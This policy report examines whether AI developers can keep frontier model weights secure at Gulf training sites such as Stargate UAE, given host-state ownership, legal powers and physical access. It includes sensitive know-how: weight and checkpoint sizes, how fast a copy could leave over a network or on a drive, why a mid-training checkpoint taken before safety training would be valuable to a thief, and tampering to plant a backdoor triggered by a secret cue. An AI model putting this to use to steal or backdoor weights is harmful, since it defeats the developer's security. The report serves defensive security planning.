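# Frontier AI training sites in foreign countries and the host state's physical access

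## The campuses, their owners, and what a training run keeps on site

A frontier AI training site is a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one connects tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months. The chips use so much electricity that the industry measures its sites in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). Since 2025, American AI developers and cloud companies have been planning and building sites of this size outside the United States. The biggest plans are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, where energy is cheap and state-backed investors have capital.

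A developer training a model at a foreign site can run every computer in the building and control little else. A local company, often with ties to the government, may own the land and the building. A utility supplies the power, and telecoms firms own the cables that connect the developer to its machines. All of them answer to the host state, the country where the data centre stands, including its ministries, police and intelligence services. The host state therefore has some degree of physical access, because it can enter the site, touch or open the equipment, or reach the cables and utilities that serve it, whereas a remote hacker must first find a way in. The question is whether a developer can still keep a model secret and intact while it trains, particularly if one training run spans several host countries.

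### The sites and the parties behind them

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plan was for 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the buildings.

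Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the local partner that builds the halls at this site, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, so unusually little separates the landlord from the host state.

The chips may belong to G42 as well. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry Epoch AI updated on 18 November 2026, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks data centre construction through satellite images, company disclosures and chip supply. Its listing is an estimate, and the official announcements do not settle who owns the chips. If the estimate is right, OpenAI would be renting the machines as well as the building, and G42 would have an owner's ordinary reasons to open, repair and replace the machines.

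Microsoft has kept more under its own control. It describes exporting chips from the United States for "our datacenters" across the UAE. In November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there (the A100 is an older model used as a unit of comparison), according to *Microsoft's $15.2B UAE investment turns Gulf State into test case*. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) put its US export licences at the equivalent of more than 60,400 A100s. But Microsoft is expanding through G42. Khazna will supply a further 200 MW, which should start coming online before the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report preserved in LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*. Microsoft also holds a $1.5 billion stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board. The stake gives Microsoft some insight into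 its landlord's business, but a board seat would not stop a UAE officer with a warrant from entering a site.

The central company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, a state-owned firm that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman set up in May 2025 with backing from the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund (Soliman, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, 2026). *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that Humain first planned for up to 500 MW of AMD equipment and as much again from Nvidia over five years, starting with an order of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Humain also signed a $5 billion accord with Amazon for an "AI Zone" that would run AI services on Amazon's cloud platform. By September 2026 Humain was aiming for more than 6 GW, according to a Bloomberg report published in Arabic by Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*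 (2026). Much less capacity has an American operator, a size and a date attached. Amazon plans to offer up to 50 MW in the first Saudi AI zone by 2028, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft expected to open a Saudi cloud region to customers in November 2026, with no stated capacity.

OpenAI has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in foreign countries other than these two and dropped the brand from newer projects, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The table also includes Amazon's older cloud region in Bahrain because it is an American-run site in a third Gulf state, although it was never an AI training campus. Iranian strikes knocked it out in the spring of 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from the announcements and press reports named here.

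| Site | Planned and working capacity | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Power and fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW planned; 0 MW working on 18 November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate | Land: –. Building: Khazna (G42) | G42 (likely) | OpenAI and Oracle | Nuclear, solar and gas power. Fibre: – |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 MW expansion planned; older sites working, capacity – | Land: –. Expansion: Khazna (G42) | Microsoft | Microsoft | – |
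| Humain's own data centres, Saudi Arabia | Over 6 GW planned; working capacity – | Humain (state-owned). Land: – | Humain, from Nvidia and AMD | Humain | – |
| First Saudi AI zone | Up to 50 MW from Amazon by 2028 | – | – | Amazon | – |
| Amazon's cloud region, Bahrain | Out of service as of September 2026 | – | – | Amazon | – |

The owners of the land and fibre are the hardest to identify. Neither the Emirati launch text nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* identifies who owns the land under the campus or whose cables will connect it to the outside world. The fibre operator matters because it can monitor the campus's traffic or cut it off.

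The power supply is easier to trace, and it comes from Abu Dhabi's own companies. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, named the utilities Ewec and Taqa and the renewables firm Masdar as suppliers, and estimated that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current demand. Taqa, the Abu Dhabi National Energy Company, holds 60 per cent of the company behind Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant due to start in 2029. Ewec will buy all the plant's net output and counts AI data centres among the main reasons for rising demand, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026). A Chinese company, China Energy Engineering Corporation, has the construction contract.

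The UAE government has also asserted a role in protecting these sites. In November 2026 its head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, told a conference that operators must secure data centres "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". He said this protection must extend to the substations, cable routes and subsea links, and to every vendor with remote access, as Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reported. This is sound advice for defending against Iran or criminals, but it would also bring the host's security officials into contact with every system that keeps the site running, which is a problem for a developer worried about the host state itself.

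### How far Stargate UAE has got

Builders began clearing the land in June 2025. A satellite image of 16 November 2025 shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, said that more than 5,000 workers were on site and that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By September 2026 the date had slipped to the fourth quarter, according to Khazna, and El Colombiano described the first phase as almost finished.

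In its entry of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the working capacity as zero and expected the two buildings to open in December. The zero was an inference, since the newest image in the entry was by then a year old. For the December date, Epoch AI relied on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule and due to open the same month. In late 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster. The first 200 MW was therefore close to opening in November 2026, but none of this evidence shows it running.

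Expansion from there to 1 GW is far less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, which assumes eight more 100 MW buildings, none of them visible in the last image. G42 itself was more cautious in October 2025, expecting the full gigawatt to take three years. A year later Zanon wrote that everything beyond the first 200 MW was still only planned. The UAE is meanwhile considering whether to spread the rest of the 5 GW campus around the country to protect it from air attack, though Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site. The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for this phase, but most sources still use it.

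Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW, if it opens on schedule, will have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison) and cost $7.6 billion. The full gigawatt would match about two million H100s and cost $37.9 billion.

### What the developers say they will run there

Two kinds of work could fill these halls: training, which produces a model, and inference, which is running a finished model for its users, as when someone asks ChatGPT a question. The partners' public statements are mostly about inference. The Emirati launch text promises "low latency inferencing", meaning a short delay before an answer arrives. The Commerce Department wrote of quick service to nearly half the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and OpenAI used the same radius. In November 2026 OpenAI's policy lead for the region listed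 the areas of cooperation as energy, government enablement, investment and AI deployment, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026). Microsoft said that its chips in the UAE give access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself.

Patel and colleagues described the campus as a hub for "AI training and inference demands", and argued for it partly on the grounds that data centres in the United States are short of power. That shortage would be as much a reason to move training abroad as inference. Being near users would not be a reason to train abroad, because no user is waiting for a response while a model trains. None of these announcements and reports shows a completed, ongoing or scheduled frontier training run at a Gulf site.

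The developers could still switch a site between serving users and training without rebuilding anything, because Nvidia's GB300 systems do both. A company short of chips at home also has a reason to use the ones it has abroad. The difference between the two uses matters less for security than it might seem, because even a site that only serves users must hold a complete copy of the finished model.

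### Weights, optimizer state and checkpoints

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that are set during training. At each step, the chips measure how badly the current weights predict a batch of data, work out which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), and apply a version of that change. After many steps, the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

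Size is easy to work out. Take a model of one trillion parameters, the usual word for individual weights. Chips commonly store each weight for inference in two bytes, so

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

That agrees with Patel and colleagues, who wrote that finished weights fit into "only a few terabytes" no matter how many billions of dollars went into them. Someone copying the weights could compress each one to one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality, and leave with 1 TB or 0.5 TB.

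A run in progress needs more than the weights. Most developers use an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, from the family of Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014. For every weight Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). With g as the newest gradient, it updates them at each step:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

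β₁ and β₂ are fixed fractions just below one that set how slowly older gradients fade from the averages. Adam then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m divided by the square root of v (after a small correction for the early steps), so a weight whose gradients consistently point one way moves further than one whose gradients fluctuate. The two averages make up the optimizer state. A run restarted without it has to rebuild the averages and may lose progress in the meantime.

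Training code usually holds the weights and both averages in full precision, at four bytes a number. The weights, m and v take 4 TB each, or 12 TB in all. Some newer optimizers, such as Muon, keep only one average for most weights, which brings the total down towards 8 TB. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole set. Chips in a cluster of this size fail all the time, so developers save checkpoints often to avoid losing much progress. A site therefore holds several saved versions of the model in storage, besides the live copy in the chips.

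Twelve terabytes fits on one large solid-state drive, which is small enough for a coat pocket. The live copy is also compact. A standard GB300 rack has 72 chips with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 20 TB in total, so the complete state of the trillion-parameter model would fit in one rack. A real run also needs memory for intermediate results and uses many more racks. Large runs process many batches in parallel, so many groups of racks each hold a full set of weights.

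At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server, copying 2 TB out over a network takes about 27 minutes, and a full checkpoint takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Patel and colleagues recommend that operators monitor and limit every channel through which weights could leave. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the same transfers would take about 18 days and 111 days. A cap does not stop somebody from carrying out a drive, which is one reason physical access is a different problem from hacking. A cap is also hard to combine with a training run across several countries, whose sites have to exchange large updates by design.

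Two other things on site are worth taking. The first is a checkpoint from the middle of a run, which usually predates the stage in which the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief would not have to undo that training. The second is the training code, configuration files, logs and some or all of the training data. A rival that wanted to build its own model could learn from these how the developer gets its results, and they take up far less space than the weights.

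### Three harms and five security levels

A host state could harm a run in three ways, which call for different defences. The first is copying, which means taking the weights, a checkpoint or the code while leaving the original in place. The developer may never notice the theft, and no one can reverse it once a foreign government has the files. Copying requires only read access, and an inference site is as exposed to it as a training site.

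Tampering means changing the data before training, the code, the chips' internal software or the weights. The aim might be to spoil the run or to plant a behaviour that appears only on a secret cue. A developer can detect a change to a stored checkpoint by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of a copy at home. This check can't detect changes made to the data before the weights existed, because both copies will contain the resulting flaws and their fingerprints will match.

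Loss of access is the crudest of the three and the easiest to notice. It can happen because the power goes off, soldiers close the gate, or a missile hits the site. A developer with a recent checkpoint in another country loses only the work done since that save, plus the months it may take to find other chips. Without a copy elsewhere, the data may be unrecoverable. According to EnterpriseAM, Amazon said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved out before the region went offline.

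To say how strong a defence is, much of the field uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2024. Each of its five security levels (SL) refers to the strongest attacker that a system would probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking services.
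- SL5: operations to which the most capable of those services give top priority.

At SL4, RAND assumes an attacker with about a hundred skilled people, a year and $10 million. At SL5, it assumes about a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion. A host state may have far less skill and money, but it can use inspection orders, building permits or arrests to gain some of the access that would take a foreign intelligence service those years and that money. A rating given to a site in Texas for its security against remote attackers therefore does not carry over unchanged to the same equipment in Abu Dhabi.

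## What host law lets a government demand

A host state's legal power over a data centre comes mostly from ordinary laws on crime, telecoms and national security, which officials could apply to an AI campus as easily as to a bank. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), these powers may let a government force companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and even close allies have legal systems that do not always match American interests. Brookings plans to compare countries in later papers. The UAE is the natural place to start because it has the largest site and its government publishes English versions of many of its laws, though not of the law that grants the widest powers.

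### Searches, seizures and handover orders

Emirati officials can gain access to a training site most directly through a criminal investigation. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (38) of 2022 Promulgating the Criminal Procedures Law* (2022), a prosecutor investigating a charge can search any place and seize anything that may help reveal the truth (article 72). The prosecutor can also search devices, networks, information systems and computer programs, or appoint experts to do so (article 73). Anyone who has an item investigators want must hand it over when ordered or face the penalties for refusing to testify (article 76).

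No judge has to approve these steps. The law makes the Public Prosecution part of the judicial authority (article 5), so a prosecutor's signature counts as judicial authorisation. To record conversations, a prosecutor needs the approval of the Attorney General, who heads the Public Prosecution. The police can also seal a place that contains evidence and post guards there. Anyone affected may complain to the chief judge of the local court, but must submit the complaint through the prosecutors (article 60).

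Officials need an offence to investigate, and Emirati law has some very broad ones. According to *The UAE State Security Apparatus*, a 2022 study by MENA Rights Group, a legal advocacy organisation in Geneva, the cybercrime law treats content as unlawful if it is meant to harm any of the state's interests or to reduce public confidence in its institutions. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about politics could produce text that a prosecutor would consider unlawful on those grounds, and the servers would then be evidence.

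A prosecutor may return seized property before the case ends (article 78), but the owner of a model would get back the drive without knowing whether anybody had copied the model.

None of these articles mentions passwords or encryption keys. The handover power applies to "any item" that investigators need to seize or review, so it is unclear whether it covers a key that a developer keeps on a server in the United States.

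### The telecoms regulator

A training site sends its data over a carrier's cables, and carriers in the UAE need a licence under the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications*. The regulator's board can issue instructions on national-security grounds with Cabinet approval (article 10). The law does not itself require carriers to build interception equipment into their networks, but an instruction or a licence condition could. Eavesdropping on phone calls is a crime unless the "competent judicial authorities", which appear to include prosecutors, have permitted it (article 72 bis 2).

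An AI developer would not normally be a licensee, because the law treats a network that serves only one owner as private. But nobody may connect telecommunications equipment to a network without the regulator's permission (article 42), and that probably includes the switches that join a cluster to the outside world. Anyone who refuses to let officials in or to let them inspect equipment faces a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams, or about $13,600 to $272,000 (article 74). The fine would mean little to a company with billions of dollars of chips on site, but the law also allows confiscation of equipment used in breach of the rules (article 76), which would matter more.

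### State security and emergency powers

The State Security Apparatus, the UAE's domestic intelligence service, has the broadest powers and reports only to the president. The original law, *Federal Law No. 4 on State Security* (1974), appeared in the Official Gazette, but the government never published the 2003 law that replaced it, although the constitution requires publication within two weeks. MENA Rights Group worked from a copy obtained by a group campaigning for Emirati detainees. Human Rights Watch (2019) also obtained a copy, but not the 2011 decree that amended the law, so the current wording may differ.

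Three articles in the 2003 text matter most for a data centre. Article 17 makes the decisions of the service's president binding on other security bodies and "relevant bodies in the state". Article 19 lets the service require files and information with the cooperation of government authorities, but it seems to be aimed at public bodies, so it may not give the service a right to a private company's files. Article 20 is more worrying because it lets the service set up offices inside any company in which the government has invested. The state fund Mubadala took a stake in G42, OpenAI's local partner, in 2020, which would allow a security office there. Read literally, the article might even apply to OpenAI, because the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has bought shares in it, though there is no sign that the service has ever claimed this.

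Emirati law is inconsistent about whether a company with government ownership counts as a government entity. The telecoms law excludes commercial companies, even government-owned ones, while the *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* includes any company in which government bodies hold at least 25 per cent.

The service also has power over the people at a site. Its agents can search and detain suspects, and its president can hold someone for up to 90 days before a prosecutor sees them, or deport a foreigner. The 1974 law limited arrests ordered by the service's director to 15 days. MENA Rights Group documents cases in which critics and activists were arrested, tortured and secretly detained. These cases show how freely the service uses its powers over individuals, but they show little about how it treats foreign companies.

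In an emergency, the UAE government can use further powers under *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws*. These include censoring telecommunications, "including Internet, Intranet", and evacuating or isolating areas, according to a translation published by the human rights organisation Alkarama (2016). Under article 3, the president proposes a decree, which the Cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates approve. The decree names the area it covers and the military or civilian body in charge. The measures can last no longer than six months, according to The National's *Government joins ranks of nations with power to declare martial law*.

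Armed attack is one of the grounds for such a decree. Iran launched 3,300 missiles and drones at the UAE in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE calls for ‘Cyber Geneva Convention’* (2026).

### Protection as a reason to be inside

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti has called data centres critical national infrastructure and wants them secured "as sovereign assets". He leads the Cyber Security Council, which centrally coordinates the UAE's cyber defences, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE Cyber Security Council and Dell launch cyber security centre*. The Council has overseen a national framework that combines live monitoring, incident response and threat intelligence sharing between government and strategic industries.

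The Council's role already brings its officials into contact with private companies. Al Hammadi's *UAE has advanced cyber system to protect national security, official says* reports that Al Kuwaiti has toured the security operations rooms of government bodies and private organisations, where staff briefed him on their monitoring and early-warning systems. In November 2026 the Council agreed to explore a joint framework with Siemens Energy and the owners of critical infrastructure for protecting industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council and Siemens Energy sign MoU* (2026).

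The UAE chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), written by consultants, says a new accreditation scheme will also start to restrict which security firms can work for critical infrastructure. If the scheme covers AI campuses, a developer may have to choose security contractors from a list the host has approved.

To defend a building against hackers, a security team needs network diagrams, a list of everyone who can log in, a feed of the alarms and permission to enter in an emergency. An intelligence officer who wanted to copy a model would ask for much the same. Even if the Council has no interest in copying a model, the 2003 law lets State Security request files from any government authority, including the Council.

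Speeches, visits and a memorandum do not give the host government a legal right to enter a private server hall, but they make it awkward for a developer to refuse entry. Refusal is especially awkward because the threat from Iran is real, and the host's air defences and the Council's warnings protect the developer.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi law gives the state similar powers. The Basic Law of 1992 protects communications from interception except where a statute allows it (article 40), and it lets the king take urgent measures against a danger to the country (article 62). Under the Law of Criminal Procedure of 2013, the head of the Public Prosecution can authorise the seizure of correspondence and the recording of calls for renewable ten-day periods. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows courts to confiscate equipment used in an offence, and to close the place that provided the service if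 its owner knew about the offence (article 13). It also requires the telecoms regulator to give the security agencies technical help (article 14).

Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, founded in 2017, sets binding security controls for private companies that own or run critical infrastructure. A company can challenge a government body before the Board of Grievances, the administrative court, but that court cannot hear cases about acts of sovereignty, which could well include a security order.

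Humain's ownership may matter more than any of these laws. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company and has been prime minister since 2022. Where Humain owns the building and chips and runs the machines, the state would not need a warrant to open them. An American developer renting from Humain would have little protection beyond its contract.

### What allies can demand

The United States and Britain also have laws that let the state intercept communications or make providers help, as Zawya's *Comparative overview of Telecommunications Regulations in US, UK and UAE* notes. As written, British law is in some ways more intrusive than Emirati law. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a technical capability notice on a telecoms operator, a term broad enough to cover cloud companies. The operator must then maintain the technical means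 to comply with warrants, which can include removing encryption that it applied itself. Section 99 allows warrants for interfering with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information", which would include model weights. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand encryption keys, and refusing in a national-security case carries up to five years in prison.

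A dispute over these powers became public in February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple had designed Advanced Data Protection, the service that encrypts these backups, so that Apple held no keys. It withdrew the service from British users rather than weaken it, and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

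Section 255 of the Act forbids a company from revealing that it has received a notice. Apple told members of the US Congress that, if it had received one, British law would bar it from telling them. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users' data.

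The dispute shows that a gag can keep an ally's legislature from learning about an order, and that a leak did more than the legal safeguards to make this one public. But Apple could complain to a judge, and it could read the law under which the Home Office had acted.

India, where Google announced plans for a gigawatt-scale AI hub in October 2025, has fewer checks. Under section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000, the government can direct anyone in charge of a computer to intercept, decrypt or hand over information, and refusal carries up to seven years in prison. A senior home ministry official normally signs the order, and a committee of other officials reviews it. Rules under the Act also require companies to keep the orders secret. Norway's Intelligence Service Act of 2020 makes providers help the foreign intelligence service collect cross-border traffic, but the service needs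 permission from the Oslo District Court to search that traffic.

| Host | Who approves access | Is the law public? | Where a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, criminal case | A prosecutor | Yes | The chief judge, against the sealing of a site |
| UAE, state security | The service itself | No | No court oversight, according to MENA Rights Group |
| Saudi Arabia | The head of the Public Prosecution, for communications | Yes | Board of Grievances, except for acts of sovereignty |
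| UK | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Yes | Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| India | A senior home ministry official | Yes | Committee of officials; the High Courts |

For a developer, the most useful difference between hosts is whether someone outside the security services must approve a search beforehand. A judge may approve a bad request, but a government would find it hard to justify copying an American company's model for a local rival to any judge on national security grounds.

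### Data embassies

One proposed solution is a data embassy, a data centre that the host and a second country agree to treat as under the second country's law instead of the host's. In the working example, Estonia keeps copies of important state registers, such as its land and population records, in a government-owned data centre in Betzdorf, Luxembourg, under a treaty signed in June 2017. Estonia wanted to be able to keep governing if an invasion or a cyberattack destroyed the servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent.

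The two governments needed a special treaty because ordinary diplomatic law would probably not have covered the servers. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host's agents may not enter a mission's premises without the consent of its head (article 22). But the premises are the buildings used "for the purposes of the mission" (article 1), meaning work such as representing the sending state and negotiating with the host (article 3). Training a commercial model would not easily count as such work.

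A host can also object when an embassy claims a building as part of its mission. After French investigators began searching a mansion in Paris, Equatorial Guinea claimed that the building belonged to its mission. In 2020 the International Court of Justice ruled against Equatorial Guinea, holding that a building does not acquire diplomatic status if the host objects in good time and the objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. If the United Arab Emirates made such an objection, the American embassy could not give a server hall in Abu Dhabi diplomatic status just by claiming it.

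A host state can make any site it chooses inviolable by treaty, even one as large as an AI training site. CERN, the European physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, has inviolable premises under its agreements with both countries. It draws around 200 MW when its accelerators are running, as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE would need for its chips.

A treaty barring the UAE from entering Stargate UAE would be difficult because of who owns and uses the site. CERN is an organisation of member governments that runs its own buildings, and Estonia stores its own records, but Stargate UAE has an Emirati landlord and a private American user. The UAE would have to promise not to enter its own national champion's property, and the United States would have to take responsibility for a site run by companies it does not control. The treaty would also have to settle who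 polices the site, inspects it for fire safety and investigates any deaths among its thousands of construction workers.

The Gulf states have been promoting their own versions. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have a data centre for its exclusive use, a company could run one under a foreign state's law if the two governments agreed, or a local provider could host customers' data under the jurisdiction of a foreign state's courts. An American training site would fit the second arrangement best.

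CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as war with Iran approached, still described both the Saudi and Emirati versions of the digital embassy as proposals. Khaleej Times reported that in September 2026 Talal AlKaissi, a senior executive at G42, presented "digital embassies" at a conference as a concept that would let countries replicate critical digital capabilities. Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure* describes Stargate UAE as a platform for other countries' data-sovereignty needs. Such an arrangement is closer to what Estonia has than to what OpenAI would need, because it is designed to protect governments' data and does not obviously cover a company's unfinished model.

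Even a good treaty would change only the legal position. If Emirati officers entered the data hall, the UAE would be breaking a promise to Washington instead of enforcing its own law, and the political consequences would be considerably worse. The treaty would not stop a technician from copying a drive, and Abu Dhabi would still supply the electricity.

### When the host orders and Washington forbids

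If an Emirati prosecutor ordered OpenAI's staff in Abu Dhabi to hand over a checkpoint, refusing would be an offence under article 76 of the Criminal Procedures Law. Handing it over could violate US export controls, and a wilful breach of those carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

American law might not forbid the transfer. A January 2025 rule would have placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A ban would more likely come from conditions on the chip licences or from a letter requiring the company to get a licence for this particular transfer. The export regulations have no general exemption for transfers ordered by a foreign court or prosecutor.

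American courts show some leniency toward companies caught between two countries' laws. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a lower court should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit over its failure to produce bank records, because Swiss law had blocked their release and the company had tried in good faith to obtain them. That case concerned evidence in a civil dispute, so a company could not count on the same leniency after giving a frontier model to a foreign government.

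Customers' conversations, which an inference site would handle in large quantities, have clearer legal protection than model weights. The US Stored Communications Act bars American providers from giving the content of communications to a foreign government unless an exception applies. The CLOUD Act of 2018 added an exception for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. To qualify, a country must meet standards on privacy and the rule of law, and its orders must be open to review by a court or another independent authority. Judging by their written law, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would struggle to meet those conditions. The Stored Communications Act does not protect weights, because they are not a customer's communications.

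The CLOUD Act also weakens Washington's moral position. It requires American providers to produce customer data under their control wherever they store it, so a US court can demand an Emirati customer's files from a server in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati official could reasonably argue that the UAE has at least as strong a claim to data stored on its own soil.

A company's best hope in such a conflict would be to tell Washington quickly so that the two governments could settle it, as happened at least in part with Apple. The host's secrecy rules could prevent that. Article 63 of the Criminal Procedures Law punishes anyone who learns about items through a search and passes the information to someone with no right to it. According to MENA Rights Group, article 22 of the cybercrime law also sets a prison term for using the internet to send an organisation documents or data that may harm the state's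 interests or reputation. A prosecutor could apply either article to an engineer who emailed head office about a raid.

The government might also give the order to another company, such as Khazna, G42 or the carrier that runs the cables. An official who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington would do this and tell the company to keep it secret. Khazna or G42 might then be breaking promises it had made to the United States in return for the chips, but OpenAI would face no conflict of laws because it would not know about the order.

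If the order did go to the developer, its employees in the country would face most of the risk, because the police can detain them. The developer can reduce that risk by ensuring that nobody in the UAE has the authority or the keys to release a model. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could then truthfully say that only colleagues in the United States can release one, and officials would have to try to get it through physical access to the building and equipment instead.

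## Construction, equipment shipments and people on site

People can get physical access to a training site long before it holds a model. A spy among the builders of Stargate UAE, for example, could have hidden a device in the structure for use after OpenAI moved in. Later, freight handlers, customs officers, installers and repair technicians get close to the machines themselves. The best-documented examples of what a host state can do at these stages come from Moscow, where the Soviet Union had similar opportunities with a new American embassy and its office equipment.

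### The embassy building in Moscow

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals. The building terms, signed in December 1972, let the host country supply the materials and build the foundations and structure, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. They reserved only the interior of the top four floors for the owner's builders. Work on the American office building began in 1979.

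The Americans expected bugs and thought they could neutralise any they found, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). But Soviet workers cast parts of the structure off site with no American supervision. On site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, and the cameras and perimeter sensors soon stopped working after "mishaps". American blueprints also gave the purpose of almost every room, which showed the Soviets where the sensitive areas would be.

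The Soviet Union took far more care over its own embassy in Washington. About 30 of its staff watched an average of 100 American workers, allowed only concrete poured on site, inspected all materials before use and often stopped work when they had doubts.

In 1982 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, sent a team to the new US embassy being built in Moscow. The team found the building "honeycombed with insecurities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). Soviet workers stayed on the job until 17 August 1985, when the American project director told the contractor to stop. The building was then 65 per cent complete.

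Inspectors then searched it in silence, in case some of the bugs were live, and often in the dark because the power had failed. They found steel reinforcing bars that Soviet workers had turned into transmitters, bugs where metal beams met, and a power source buried in a wall. The workers had also mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. The Senate committee thought the system would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to counter fully.

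In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, a file showing how the agency had bugged the new US embassy building in Moscow, along with a case of the devices it had used. Even this did not settle whether the building was secure, because Strauss replied that people would assume Bakatin had left a quarter of the bugs out.

The repair of the bugged U.S. embassy building in Moscow took until 2000. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*) that every study had concluded that a secure building would have to be a new one. In 1990 the State Department estimated that demolition and rebuilding would cost $270 million. Congress's auditors at the GAO said in *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) that this might be too low. The government eventually chose a cheaper plan for which Congress appropriated $240 million.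 American builders with Top Secret clearance took the building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland.

The U.S. chancery in Moscow cost about $376 million, including the money spent before 1985, according to Deseret News' *Is U.S. Chancery Rising Again in Moscow?*. The original budget was $65 million. Diplomats moved their sensitive work to the new floors and used the old ones, which they called "dirty", for clerical and other routine work.

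### What builders could hide in a data centre

Microphones would be of little use in a data hall, because the fans and pumps are loud and conversations there would not reveal model weights. They would be more useful in the offices and control room, where engineers discuss faults, passwords and colleagues. A hidden camera could film someone typing a password.

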